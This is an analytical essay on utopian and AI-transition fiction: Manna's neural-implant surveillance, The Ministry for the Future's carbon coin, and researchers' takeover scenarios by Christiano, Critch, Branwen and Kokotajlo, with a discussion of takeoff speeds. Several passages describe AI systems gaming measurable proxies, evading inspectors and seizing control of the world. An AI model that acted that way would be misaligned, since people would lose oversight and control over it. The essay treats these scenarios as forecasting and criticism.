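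On the third day Linda tells him about Vertebrane. Robotic surgeons replace three vertebrae in a person's neck with a computer and route every nerve signal to and from the brain through it. Among other things, the computer can place calls, translate, paint arrows on the walls for someone who is lost, and exercise the body while its owner watches a film. Roughly half the population, the "Vites", live almost entirely in virtual worlds, and some of them look forward to giving up their bodies and keeping their brains on a rack.

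Jacob finds the racks creepy. He settles in a village modelled on old Williamsburg, where people build their own houses, grow food and trade simple crafts, and he makes clay pots. The choice suits the character, because nobody times him even though most of the work is as simple as what he did at fifteen.

### A billion shares

The share sale is hard to reconcile with the story's own figures. Jacob's roommate, Burt, likes to remind him that billions of people were living on a dollar or two a day at the turn of the century. A share would have cost them between 500 and 1,000 days' income, so most of the billion buyers must have come from richer countries. With so many buyers there, it's hard to see how an American with a master's degree never heard of the scheme.

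The spending is also very low. Divided among a billion people, $600 billion comes to $600 each for farms, mines, factories and robots, when a single vision module costs $8,000 in 2023. Brain partly answers this by having robots build more robots from materials the company already owns, so the money only has to pay for the first generation. Nearly four decades also pass before Jacob arrives. But the plan needed automated factories at the start, when the breakthrough in vision was still years away.

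The last chapter doesn't say what happens to people without a share, who are still in the dormitories. Brain has about 400,000 newcomers arriving in Australia every day, so all billion places would fill in under seven years. Burt gets one only because Jacob never married and has a share to spare. Australia's first principle is that everyone is equal, yet a person's chance of living there depends on whether someone in the family had $1,000 to invest decades ago. Burt used to ask Jacob whether he had thought about the starving while he splashed in his parents' swimming pool, and someone could ask both of them the same question about their life in Australia.

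### The referees

Vertebrane records everything its owner sees, hears and does. Robots called referees, or "refs", watch the recordings live and step in when somebody breaks a rule or seems about to. If a man runs at someone with a raised bat, a ref disconnects his brain from his muscles, takes over his body and has him detained for retraining. Screaming obscenities in public also gets a person detained.

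Jacob asks whether this is just Manna again. Linda says no, because a Vertebrane user is "always in control", whereas Manna gives orders and shocks people through a collar if they are slow. (Jacob's own account of Manna doesn't mention a collar.) A few minutes later she explains what the refs do, which contradicts her claim about control. Jacob had felt a chill up his spine at the mention of voices, but he responds to this explanation only by saying that it must cut down on crime.

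The system has some safeguards. It logs who walked past a house, but also who looked that up. Only the refs can see a person's recordings unless that person publishes them. The citizens also make the rules, which may be the most important difference between the two countries. Both justify surveillance by pointing to terrorism, and Australia's is far more intrusive than America's, so nearly everything depends on who controls it. Brain has Linda cover that in three sentences, and he spends longer describing a window that can turn into stained glass.

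Later Jacob asks what would stop someone from taking over the system and creating an army of zombies. Linda, who admits she's no engineer, answers that Vertebrane doesn't blindly run programs. She compares it to a person, who examines each new idea and would reject a lesson in cutting off their own arm. She says Vertebrane also has a stricter moral code than most people, so nobody can take it over.

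This answer is weak, because people do get talked into terrible things one idea at a time. More seriously, Linda considers only an outsider seizing the machine, and not that the machine itself, which has access to the muscles of a billion people, might be misaligned. Few readers would have asked about that in 2003, though it's the first thing a reader of *AI 2027* would ask.

### What Brain wanted done

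Brain also made the case in essays. *Robotic Nation* describes how he took his children to McDonald's and found a touch-screen kiosk in the play area. He took kiosks and self-service checkouts as the first sign of a change that would put over half of American workers out of a job by 2055. He calculated that a $10,000 humanoid robot replacing three people who each work six hours a day would pay for itself in four months. At the minimum wage of the time, $5.15 an hour, those three workers cost about $93 a day, so his estimate holds if the robot never breaks down.

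The essay and the story tell much the same history at different speeds:

| Event | *Manna* | *Robotic Nation* |
|---|---|---|
| Airliners fly without pilots | 2015 | possibly 2015 |
| Robots that can see well enough for ordinary work | prototypes by about 2024 | reaching the market by 2025 |
| First fully robotic fast-food restaurant | about 2025, as a test | 2031 |
| Robots replace service workers on a large scale | by 2030 | from about 2030 |

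The gap of about six years for the restaurant suggests that Brain didn't hold firmly to any particular date. When the essay appeared, Slashdot's *Will Humanoid Robots Take All the Jobs by 2050?* (2003) asked readers whether he might be close even if he was off by 10 or 20 years.

The remedy in Brain's essays is much milder than the Australia of *Manna*. *Robotic Freedom* proposed paying every American citizen $25,000 a year and listed sixteen possible sources of money. Advertisements on the backs of banknotes would raise about $25 a person. Alaska's oil fund, which paid each resident $1,500 in 2002, was a more serious precedent. The idea closest to 4GC was a national mutual fund that would take perhaps 20% of the shares in every company and pay the dividends to everyone. A law would create this fund, whereas 4GC needed a billion willing buyers.

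Brain answered his critics in *Robotic Nation FAQ*. Some feared that a stipend would create a nation of alcoholics. He replied that his wife, her retired parents and his rich friends didn't need jobs and hadn't become alcoholics. Others pointed out that the American economy produced only $10 trillion a year. The stipend would have cost about $7.5 trillion, counting children, as his own examples do. He replied that payments could start at $500 per person and rise over one or two decades, and that the extra spending would soon double the economy. This growth forecast is too optimistic, because much of the money would come from taxes, and taxpayers would otherwise have spent or invested at least some of it.

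Brain replied to readers who called him a socialist that he had started three businesses and that his plan had nothing to do with collective ownership. This is a fair defence of the stipend, but it doesn't work for the Australia Project, where one company holds all the resources on behalf of everybody and nobody owns even a shirt. The FAQ doesn't discuss the share sale or the refs.

The essays and the novel disagree on a more basic point, whether the rich need other people as customers. In the FAQ, Brain warns that "no one will benefit" from mass unemployment, because businesses need customers with money to spend. That gives even the rich a selfish reason to support a stipend. In *Manna* the customers disappear and the rich still live in luxury behind city walls, because their robots can make whatever they want. "The rich have no need for us anymore," Burt says. If Burt is right, the rich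 have no such reason, and supporters of a stipend would have to win a political fight against people who would lose by it.

Brain kept working on the idea and returned to it at length in *Basic Income* (2014), but he never offered much advice on how to get it adopted. The FAQ's final question is how to make the plan happen, and he suggested that readers email their friends about the articles.

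## The Ministry for the Future, a transition told in many voices (2020)

Brain relied on his readers and their email to get his plan adopted. How plans get adopted is the main subject of *The Ministry for the Future*, a novel by the American writer Kim Stanley Robinson published in October 2020. The book follows the world's turn away from fossil fuels over about thirty years, starting in the mid-2020s, and has no AI takeoff.

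Most books about a better society begin after the difficult transition to it. Robinson told Derrick O'Keefe, in *Imagining the End of Capitalism With Kim Stanley Robinson* (2020), that the habit goes back to Thomas More, whose Utopians dug a trench across a peninsula to make it an island. Later writers also separated the good society from their readers by space or time, a gap Robinson calls the Great Trench. The hero of Edward Bellamy's *Looking Backward* sleeps through more than a century of change. Brain's Jacob enters the better society with a share his father bought decades earlier.

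Robinson disliked the trench because it helped people dismiss a better society as something that will never happen. He thought inventing the society was fairly easy, since "you just make up some rules about how things should work". Telling the story of how to get there was harder, and he called it "almost an empty niche". He also doubted that a revolution could install a whole new system without mass disruption. He wanted change in steps, from today's capitalism to heavier public spending, then to social democracy and democratic socialism, and eventually to an economy that has no name yet.

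### Two people and a crowd

The novel has 106 chapters in 576 pages, and some are barely a paragraph long. Two characters appear throughout. Mary Murphy, a former foreign minister of Ireland, heads the ministry, a body in Zurich that governments set up under the Paris climate agreement to represent future generations. Frank May is an American aid worker who survives the disaster in the first chapter and never fully recovers. Many of the other narrators are unnamed.

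The academic blog Crooked Timber held a seminar on the novel, and Henry Farrell (2021) edited the seminar as *The Ministry of the Future*. In *Response* (2021), his reply to the contributors, Robinson explained where his other kinds of chapter came from. He had dramatised many bureaucratic meetings in earlier books and thought everybody would be relieved to read notes instead. The riddles come from Anglo-Saxon literature, where some have more than one right answer. The chapters narrated by a photon and a carbon atom draw on a brief eighteenth-century English fad for stories told by objects such as a coin or a violin. Robinson thinks the fad died because such a narrator travels widely but can do almost nothing. The novel also includes essays, encyclopaedia articles, and conversations between a smooth radio host and a grumpy guest.

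Robinson called the eyewitness account "the great discovery" of the book. He read collections of such accounts, including Walter Kempowski's *Swansong 1945*, and made lists of who might see what. Eyewitnesses often speak years after an event, when everybody knows it mattered, so they can tell in a page or two what happened, what it changed and how it affected their own lives. This helps Robinson cover thirty years, because he can go from a riot to its consequences without narrating the months in between. It sounds natural because people remember that way.

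### From a heat wave to a currency

The story begins in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, with air so hot and humid that sweat no longer cools the body. Men take the generator and air conditioner from Frank's clinic at gunpoint. The townspeople go into the lake, but its water is warmer than they are, and only Frank survives. The heat wave kills 20 million people.

India reacts first. Voters throw out the governing party, and the new government nationalises the electricity industry and starts to remake farming. Without waiting for other countries to agree, it has the air force spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. The effect is roughly that of a large volcanic eruption. A secret group called the Children of Kali begins killing people it holds responsible for carbon emissions.

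Mary's ministry employs scientists, economists and diplomats but can do little about any of this, because it has almost no power to make anyone obey. After the Children of Kali refuse to let Frank join, he briefly kidnaps Mary and tells her that her peaceful methods won't be enough, which shakes her and persuades her more than she would like.

The ministry's main idea, the carbon coin, comes late in its work. *Our Ministry for the Future reading*, Bryan Alexander's chapter-by-chapter discussion with other readers, places the first complete melting of the Arctic's ice, in 2032, in chapter 36 and the coin in chapter 42. If the chapters run roughly in chronological order, Mary has been in office for about seven years when the coin appears.

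The proposal appears in a set of meeting notes. Someone explains what economists in the novel call the tragedy of the time horizon: people can't imagine the suffering of those who will live decades from now, so they don't charge themselves for causing it. Central banks could correct this by creating new money and paying it to anyone who protects the biosphere, but getting them to agree "would be a stretch". In the text reproduced by Green Stories, Mary nods grimly and repeats the word "stretch".

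The bankers turn Mary down. Jane Yablonski, the fictional head of the American Federal Reserve, says that it exists to protect and stabilise the dollar, "nothing else". LSE, the London School of Economics, noted that she shares her initials with Janet Yellen, a former head of the Fed. Floods later destroy Los Angeles, and attackers hit the International Monetary Fund, Swiss banks and the ministry itself. These events are more persuasive than anything Mary said at the meeting. According to SuperSummary's study guide *The Ministry for the Future*, she uses the panic that follows to press Switzerland's governing council to join the carbon coin economy together with other small, rich countries.

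Mary also makes a threat. The political scientist Jessica Green, in Crooked Timber's *Can the World’s Bankers Really Save the Climate?* (2021), considers it the linchpin of the ministry's strategy. Ordinary people would get a credit union where they could trade carbon credits instead of using private banks. If the private banks then crashed, central banks could absorb them, but only by accepting closer supervision from legislatures. If this didn't work, the ministry's allies in government could take away some of the central banks' independence. By page 294, about halfway through the book, the large central banks have agreed to issue the coin.

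### One coin per ton

Anyone who removes a ton of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere, or avoids emitting it, receives one coin. The central banks promise to buy coins back at a minimum price in ordinary money and to raise that price for decades.

Suppose a coin's minimum price is $100 and rises by 3% a year. A farmer whose soil takes up 50 tons of carbon dioxide gets 50 coins, worth at least $5,000. If she keeps them for twenty years, the banks must pay about $181 for each, or $9,030 in all. Burning a ton of coal releases roughly 2.4 tons of carbon dioxide, so a mine owner who leaves it underground earns about $240. If he would have made $20 by digging it up, he has a good financial reason to stop, whatever he thinks about the climate.

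Setting the payment requires knowing what the mine owner would have done without it. If his mine was about to close anyway, he collects the same coins for changing nothing. Sam Kortum, a Yale economist who spoke to Pricing Nature's *Could a New Global Currency Help Avoid the Climate Crisis?*, compared this to an airline passenger who asks for money to fly economy because he had been planning to fly business class. Paying only for carbon physically removed would avoid the problem, but it would also exclude the coal and oil that the coin is most needed to keep in the ground. Robinson does give some thought to checking claims, and in a passage quoted in Daily Kos' *from Ministry for the Future by Kim Stanley Robinson*, the banks pool ordinary money to hire inspectors, creating a bureaucracy so large that it is "almost a full employment plan all by itself".

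Cost is another problem. At $100 a coin, paying for 20 billion tons a year, around half of the world's current carbon dioxide emissions, would commit the banks to $2 trillion for each year's coins. Bill English, who used to work at the Federal Reserve, told Pricing Nature that all American currency amounted to about that much, and he expected a lot of inflation. Suzi Kerr of the Environmental Defense Fund made the more basic objection that somebody has to supply the workers, minerals and equipment. New money can put idle people to work in a recession, but it can't increase the supply of workers when people already have other jobs.

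Many institutions would have to agree. In the novel the big central banks act together through the Bank for International Settlements, and smaller ones may join. English thought the Federal Reserve would need permission from Congress, and a Congress willing to give it could more easily pass a climate law instead. The European Central Bank has more freedom because its second duty, after keeping prices stable, is to support the European Union's economic policies. Each country would also have to accept that some of its money-creating power was paying for work abroad.

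Robinson took the idea for the carbon coin from a 2018 paper by Delton Chen, an Australian civil engineer who appears briefly in the novel. In *Carbon Reward Policy* (2025), Chen estimates that inflation would be moderate, though he calls the assessment preliminary. In late 2022 he hoped to raise $6.5 million for a demonstration, according to Trellis' *Can a 'carbon coin' save the world?* By 2026 he was asking in *The Carbon Reward* for help with a feasibility study. No central bank has adopted the coin.

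The economist Suresh Naidu, a seminar contributor, asked why governments couldn't pay cash for each ton. He suggested that it was because central banks are the only institutions able to steer the whole world economy, and nobody is about to create a world tax office. Robinson replied that he didn't know whether cash would work as well and would like to hear economists discuss it.

### People Mary never meets

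If Robinson had told the story only from Mary's side, it would have been about a patient official who wins an argument with bankers. The other voices show the hardship involved and who bears it. One chapter features a Libyan refugee family. In another, the people of a dying Montana town agree to sell up together and move to the city so that animals can have the land. In Namibia, the African Union uses drones to drive the guards from a foreign-owned mine and gives the mine to its workers. None of these people attend Mary's meetings, and some may never have heard of the coin.

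Using many narrators also helps Robinson show an action failing. An unknown group takes everyone at the Davos economic forum hostage, cuts off the running water and makes them watch presentations about world hunger. The chapter is narrated by one of the billionaires, where a kidnapper might have found some small success to report. She comes out pleased with herself, insists that she learned nothing, and looks forward to telling the story at dinner for the rest of her life.

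The mix of forms also helps the novel cover slow institutional change, which would be hard to dramatise step by step without losing most readers. Mary's visit to India takes up a few pages of a note-taker's record. The coin is one step in a long sequence, followed by a debt strike by American students, which topples much of the financial sector, and a limit on personal fortunes. By chapter 84 the coin seems to be working, on Bryan Alexander's reading, and Mary has started asking for further reforms with China in the lead.

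An assassin from the Children of Kali narrates one chapter, explaining that the group moved from suicide bombs to drones and tries to avoid killing bystanders. The group also brings down about sixty planes, so readers have grounds to doubt him. Toke Lykkeberg's *To Capture the Present Moment, You Either Write Historical Fiction or Science* (2025) quotes the most uncomfortable argument for killing. One activist says that around a hundred people are mass murderers if you judge "from the angle of the future like you're supposed to do". The ministry exists to judge from that angle, so Mary can't easily say that the activist is using the wrong standard.

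When she asks Badim, her chief of staff, whether the ministry needs a secret wing, he invites her to imagine that it might already have one. She is furious but lets him carry on without telling her the details. The novel never reveals what he does. Belle Waring argued in the seminar that Robinson had written two books at once, a hopeful one about clever policies and a ruthless one in which murder makes those policies possible. She worried that the second would turn out to be the real one. Robinson agreed about the structure and called the hidden part an "under" novel. He said he had deliberately left too few clues so that readers would have to invent Badim's actions and decide what they would allow.

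He admitted that this could look evasive, and to some extent it is. The killings happen, emissions fall, and Robinson leaves readers to guess how far the killings caused the fall. Farrell defended the gap by pointing out that the novel has no second version in which the Children of Kali stay peaceful, just as history has none in which Gandhi took up arms. The comparison is fair, but the lack of a second version also limits what readers can learn from the book about whether violence works.

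### "Done" is the wrong word

By the last chapters, much of the world economy runs on carbon coins and people are quickly removing carbon from the atmosphere. The ministry's staff have put the Keeling Curve, the long-running record of carbon dioxide measured in Hawaii, on a poster. But Tatiana, one of Mary's colleagues, has been murdered, and Frank dies of a brain tumour. Bryan Alexander's summary ends with Mary retired, travelling the world and starting a relationship with an airship captain.

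Badim now has Mary's job. She asks whether he has someone to do the dirty work, as she had him, and he says there is nobody he trusts that much. If the secret wing exists, it has outlasted the emergency that justified it, and Badim, who knows about it, is in charge of the ministry. Brain leaves much less unresolved in his Australia, where the guide has an answer to every question.

Robinson left things open because he doesn't believe in conclusive endings. He told O'Keefe that "by the time we're done" the world might have a radically different system, then corrected himself, because "done" was the wrong word. Some of the novel's institutions also arrive late. The disaster that would justify a sunlight-reflecting scheme comes in the first chapter, but Oliver Morton, a journalist who has written a book on geoengineering, observed that the world only becomes able to govern such schemes fairly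 near the end, when it has less need of them.

### What the critics disliked

Green thought Robinson had replaced one set of unelected experts, climate negotiators, with another, bankers, and that the coin appealed to the bankers partly because it avoided democratic politics. She saw no mass movement in the novel apart from the Children of Kali, and she thought the new banking system made the resistance of fossil fuel companies disappear by magic. Robinson answered the question in her title with a flat no and listed thirteen chapters that contain collective action, including strikes, a riot, a mine takeover and mass demonstrations in China. The list shows that Green overstated her case about movements. It answers her point about the companies less well, because depicting strikes doesn't by itself explain how the most powerful opponents lost.

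The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò compared what follows the book's two great disasters. India remakes its government, farms and industry after the heat wave, while the rich world gets a new financial instrument after Los Angeles floods. He wondered whether people in the global North were leaving the risky part of the revolution to others. Robinson felt he would be criticised either way, for elitism if he wrote about central banks and for handing the hard work to people of colour if he wrote about India. He had wanted to describe a process that needed both.

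Farrell's own objection was that central bankers were unlikely to break free and save everybody, because states were turning financial networks into weapons against each other. He also found Yablonski's refusal odd, because the real Federal Reserve lent enormous sums to other central banks in 2008 to stop the world economy from crashing. That lending makes the fictional banker seem too narrow. But it also suggests that the real Federal Reserve would act abroad when American interests were at stake, which isn't the same as acting for people in 2100.

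Some reviewers liked the book less as a novel. Kirkus Reviews found that the information got in the way of the characters and the plot, and Current Affairs' *The Ministry for the Future or Do Authors Dream of Electric Jeeps* (2021) welcomed the ideas but found the book longer than it needed to be. Robinson defends his approach by saying that eyewitnesses tell instead of showing, and that he meant to break the writing-school rule against telling. He thinks a story about billions of people has to spread attention away from its heroes. Still, a reader who spends four pages with a refugee and never sees her again may understand her situation very well without caring much what becomes of her.

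The political scientist Francis Fukuyama called the novel "ludicrously unrealistic" and complained that politics takes the most optimistic possible turn every time. The refusals and murders count against that complaint, but he has a point about the larger pattern. In the novel, a new public network displaces the social media giants, although people stay on existing networks mainly because everyone else does. One of Bryan Alexander's readers, who lives in a small town, didn't believe that the Montanans would agree to leave theirs. Robinson told O'Keefe that the engineers who slow Antarctica's glaciers by pumping out the water beneath them were "a bit of wishful thinking", though he later found a serious proposal for it in the journal *Nature*. He also regretted using the word "blockchain" for the coin's encryption, and said he didn't know why he had written that the Paris Agreement forbids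 geoengineering.

Todd Tucker, who works on economic policy, observed that events keep turning out well because Robinson starts with the outcome he wants and works backwards through what would have to happen first. Robinson agreed, and said that utopian novels often begin this way. Because the ending is chosen in advance, the story can show which steps a good outcome might need but gives little evidence of how likely they are. Robinson doesn't seem to want readers to settle on his version. *Kim Stanley Robinson on the Value of Science Fiction* (2026) reports his view that reading one imagined future after another keeps people's idea of what is coming more flexible.

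### A version about AI

Robinson has talked about AI mainly as something people might use, for instance to help citizens draft policy, as in a 2024 conversation with the Centre for Future Generations. But a writer could borrow much of his novel's structure for a story about governing AI. Minutes from a regulator would work well, as would a failed proposal that succeeds years later, or testimony from workers who never meet anyone from an AI company. The timing is harder to borrow. Mary can be refused, wait for events and try again, which might fit into the fourteen years of *AI 2040* but not into a takeoff that lasts most of one year. The coin is also hard to adapt, because it needs a unit. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it comes from, but there is no agreed unit of dangerous AI, and a misaligned system might hide from inspectors. Finally, Robinson's heat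 wave is a warning that most of humanity survives, so his eyewitnesses can look back on the worst days from decades later. An AI story that ends as badly as the darker half of *AI 2027* would leave no survivors to give such accounts.

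## Researchers' AI stories and the choice between days, years and decades

Robinson could spread his novel over thirty years because the world can't stop burning fossil fuels quickly. Nobody knows how fast a change driven by AI would happen, so a writer has to choose a speed. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wanted somebody to describe the world, including the size of its economy, in every year until an intelligence explosion. He said he couldn't write even one such history "for anything except a ridiculously fast takeoff".

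Kokotajlo, then at the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, quoted that plea in the introduction to his own attempt, *What 2026 looks like* (2021). Shlegeris's difficulty is understandable. If takeoff lasts a few days, the rest of the world stays more or less as it was, and the writer has to invent only one machine's progress. If it lasts ten years, companies, armies and voters have time to respond, and the writer has to decide what each of them does and how the others react.

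Most people arguing about AI risk at the time avoided this work by staying abstract. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) aimed to check whether abstract views, especially about extinction or safety, had any plausible concrete version. Participants at two small workshops wrote short future histories, asked one another for criticism and revised them. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) gave an example of the criticism he had in mind: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The answer depends heavily on whether the government would have hours or a decade to act.

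### Four stories at different speeds

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) was the first of the researchers' stories and the slowest. Christiano, who works on AI safety, thought the usual picture of catastrophe, in which a malicious machine takes its makers by surprise, was probably wrong. In the first half of his story, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force can measure complaints more easily than safety, so it ends up with AI that is very good at reducing complaints. Companies, investors and legislators have the same problem, and people gradually lose their influence over where society is going.

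Christiano gives no dates. He says he would be scared even with several years to respond, and his story continues until humans have spread through the stars. The story moves slowly because he assumes people put AI to use across the whole economy before it outgrows them. He writes that with a fast enough takeoff, the same problems would arise inside one AI lab instead.

Almost everybody in this version can still act. Reformers push for change, and some countries "really put on the brakes", then fall behind economically and militarily. But there is no obvious moment to act, because people may never agree that things have gone wrong. This makes the story hard to dramatise, since no single scene can show the disaster. The second half of the piece ends suddenly, with automated systems failing one after another, probably during a war or some other emergency. Even this comes after a long period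 in which the systems made themselves useful and institutions came to depend on them.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, had argued earlier that his colleagues should study interactions among large numbers of AIs and institutions, but had not described how these could end in extinction. Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gave several examples. The first starts, like Brain's *Manna*, with software that does managers' jobs. Companies that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies trade with each other too quickly for banks and regulators to follow, and the courts can't show that anybody has been harmed, because goods are so cheap. Within a few years most of these companies have no human workers. The story ends when production has used up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

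Critch then changes who does what. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate and keep up. The ending stays the same because competition pushes everyone in the same direction. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone may lead and anyone who wanders off soon hurries back.

Events in his story also move quickly. On Day 1 a company releases software that negotiates business deals. By Day 60 dozens of automated organisations use it, by Day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, and by the end of the first year robots are building 100,000 free houses a day. In the second year factories begin building factories. Each takes six hours to assemble and starts five more a day. At that rate, one factory would lead to nearly ten million new ones on the tenth day, even if each worked for only a day. In Critch's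 story the process takes months, presumably because the factories run out of materials.

Critch asks readers not to concentrate on speed, but speed matters in his own versions. In one of the slow ones, citizens ask their governments to shut the companies down, and the governments conclude that they couldn't do so without a civil war. In the fast one, nobody organises a response in time. He also says that a slow war leaves more chances for a peacemaker than one that machines fight in minutes. His collaborator Thomas Krendl Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, advised looking at monopolies, regulation and unions before particular firms. Building or reforming any of these takes years, so his advice suits only the slow versions.

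At both speeds, Critch's story depends on owners losing control of what their companies aim for, which he asserts more than he explains. A company whose AI did what its shareholders wanted could join the same web of trade, and its shareholders would presumably want to keep enough farmland to feed themselves.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer and researcher, went to the other extreme in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). According to the LessWrong version, the story began as a reply in a discussion thread. Branwen wanted readers to imagine a "hard" takeoff, meaning a very fast one, that used only the kinds of neural network already known in 2022. The headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century", with the week divided into days. The researcher who starts the experiment appears mostly in brackets and is asleep for much of the first day.

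This speed requires one system to improve suddenly, use each improvement to make the next, and stay far ahead of every other system while it does so. A participant in the discussion of *It looks like you're trying to take over the narrative* found it somewhat implausible that one engineer's model would pull ahead with no crowd of specialised models around it. Very few people can act on this timescale, and an official who asks for a second opinion may run out of time. The text stops under "1 Month", and the last three headings, which extend to a century, are empty.

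Kokotajlo's story moves one year at a time. He wrote 2022, treated it as true, then wrote what would follow in 2023, and so on. Most stories, he pointed out, are written backwards from a chosen ending, as Robinson's was. His pace comes largely from assuming that a training run that cost a billion dollars in 2020 would cost ten million in 2025, a fall by a factor of about 2.5 every year. This pace gives companies, propagandists, regulators and hundreds of millions of chatbot users time to affect events. Western governments can hardly use that time, because their politicians come out of the same polarised online world as everyone else. The published story stops in 2026, before takeoff begins.

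### One change told three ways

Suppose a country of ten million people where AI goes from helping with office work to doing all of it better than people can. By the end, banks, the tax office and hospitals can't run without it. The table shows how many moves different people could complete in that time.

| Who acts, and how long one move takes | Ten days | Three years | Sixty years |
|---|---|---|---|
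| The AI company's managers, who meet daily | 10 | about 1,100 | about 21,900 |
| An ordinary firm, with one budget a year | 0 | 3 | 60 |
| Parliament, taking eighteen months over a law | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Voters, with an election every four years | 0 | 0 or 1 | 15 |
| A family, taking twenty years to raise a child | 0 | 0 | 3 |

In the ten-day version, parliament can meet but can realistically use only emergency powers that an earlier parliament created. No firm has time to consult its board, so a bank's duty manager decides alone whether to stay connected to the new system. A mother can withdraw some cash and fetch her children from school. The story becomes a thriller with perhaps a dozen characters, and the most important decisions, such as whether the tax office should keep a backup, were made before it begins.

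If the transition takes three years, firms stop hiring in the first budget and dismiss people in the second. Parliament requires a human signature on every decision about benefits, discovers that clerks are signing without reading, and has time for one more attempt. The mother's eldest daughter starts an accountancy degree in the first year and graduates into a profession that no longer hires. Her parents can spend less, but it's too late to raise her for different work. This timescale suits a political or workplace drama in which people have time to learn from about one mistake.

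In the sixty-year version, families can change things again, because how parents raise their children affects what the next voters want. The daughter grows old, and her grandson has never met anyone who did office work for money. But individual decision-makers disappear from the story. The minister who signed the first contract is long dead, and the company that sold the system may be gone too. A writer can tell this as a family saga, as *Accelerando* does with its three generations, or through many witnesses, as Robinson does. Either way, it's hard to find a scene in which the country decided anything. The forty chances to pass a law also help less than they seem to if legislators judge each law by the numbers that the AI is already good at improving, as Christiano worries.

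The speed a writer chooses also affects what the story implies people should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* argues that the slower the takeoff you expect, the less you need to get every technical detail right beforehand, and the more you should work on steering governments and companies. Someone who has read only stories of ten-day takeoffs could reasonably conclude that political work is pointless.

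### How *What 2026 Looks Like* fared

Kokotajlo published his story more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed the date could mistake the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 claims about 2022 to 2024. The yearly figures add up to 19 correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct, and seven wrong. (The post's totals for the last two categories are each one too low.) Only two of the wrong claims concern 2022 and 2023. Of the 16 claims about 2024, Spicer marked seven correct and five wrong. You would expect such a decline from Kokotajlo's method, since an error in one year becomes a premise for the next.

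Kokotajlo graded his own predictions in an interview with Clara Collier, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). His best prediction was probably for 2025, when he expected developers to focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering. He also imagined groups of AI components that would call on one another and check each other's work. He named these groups "bureaucracies", and they closely resemble today's AI agents. He correctly expected AI assistants to finally become useful in 2026, but his estimate that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by then was too low.

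Kokotajlo was wrong about chips. In his story the shortage eases in 2024 as new factories open, but in reality it got worse and most of the factories were late. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo accepted the mistake about factories but not the general lesson, and pointed out that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. His reply is fair, but chip factories matter more to an AI forecast than most physical things do.

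His largest error was about propaganda. In the story, the internet has split by 2026 into four territories, run by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin, each with its own AI censors and persuaders. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". In 2021 he had seen technology companies use their moderation to favour the left, and he assumed they would continue, with AI's help, until conservatives built their own internet, with its own email and payment systems. Instead many companies stopped, some changed sides, and no such internet appeared. He still thinks AI might be influencing opinion on a large scale without anyone noticing, which is possible.

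Kokotajlo was right about where AI would be in 2026 but wrong about part of how it would get there. This is more awkward for a transition story than his plain misses, because such stories are supposed to describe the route. He expected useful agents to come from training language models on games, starting with Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. An AI called Cicero reached roughly human level at Diplomacy in late 2022, three years earlier than he expected, but it had little to do with what followed. Companies built agents by training models on mathematics, programming and web research. He had not worked out how expensive it would be for a model to process a video game's images, or how little money it would bring in.

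He had anticipated some of this criticism. In 2021 he wrote that anyone who held the story's errors against his judgement should first produce an equally detailed story that they had written at the time and that proved more accurate. The challenge is a reasonable way to compare forecasters, and few people could meet it, but it doesn't show how far to trust the method. Other people also wrote vignettes at the workshops, and somebody would have to grade those before concluding that writing a story of the future one year at a time works well in general and didn't just work well once.

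The record also leaves out the hardest years, because Kokotajlo published the story without finishing 2027. He had meant to continue until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." In a later comment he explained that AI took over in his draft of 2027, which he found confusing to write about, and he wanted to put the rest online first. In the introduction to *AI 2027* that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said he had "chickened out". He thinks that, as a result, many readers who expected powerful AI to take more than twenty years accepted the story without realising that it was about to end in a takeover.

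OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, which limited what he could say in public, and the sequel, *AI 2027*, had to wait until 2025. *AI 2027* warned that its forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. The forecast mostly extends existing trends until then, but in 2027 of the scenario AI starts to speed up AI research, which changes the trends. Kokotajlo's good record covers years in which such feedback hardly mattered.

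### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 favours

The choice of timescale reflects an old argument between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk. Christiano defended the slow view, in which AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth becomes explosive, so the final stage looks like the continuation of a trend. Yudkowsky replied that progress can follow a smooth curve on some graph and still feel sudden to the people living through it.

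The reply on Astral Codex Ten used the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. After five years its IQ is 24, and it is useless for most purposes. Its IQ reaches 73 the next year and 219 the year after. The growth rate never changes, but the AI goes from the bottom of the normal human range to beyond the top in under a year, and anyone who could measure its IQ only roughly would get very little warning.

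In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scored ten predictions in August. One, made with 80% confidence, was that by the end of the year AI without special help would still not play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. In May Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after several months of play, and in June a newer model, Fable, finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours.

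Still, the years before takeoff have gone more as Christiano expected than as Branwen imagined. Several companies have released comparable systems within months of each other, and the public has seen most of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualized revenue of about $30.5 billion in December 2025. Revenue would have to double ten times to reach $30 trillion, which would take five years at two doublings a year. If superintelligence arrives well before AI revenue is close to that level, Yudkowsky will have been closer to the truth about the part that matters most.

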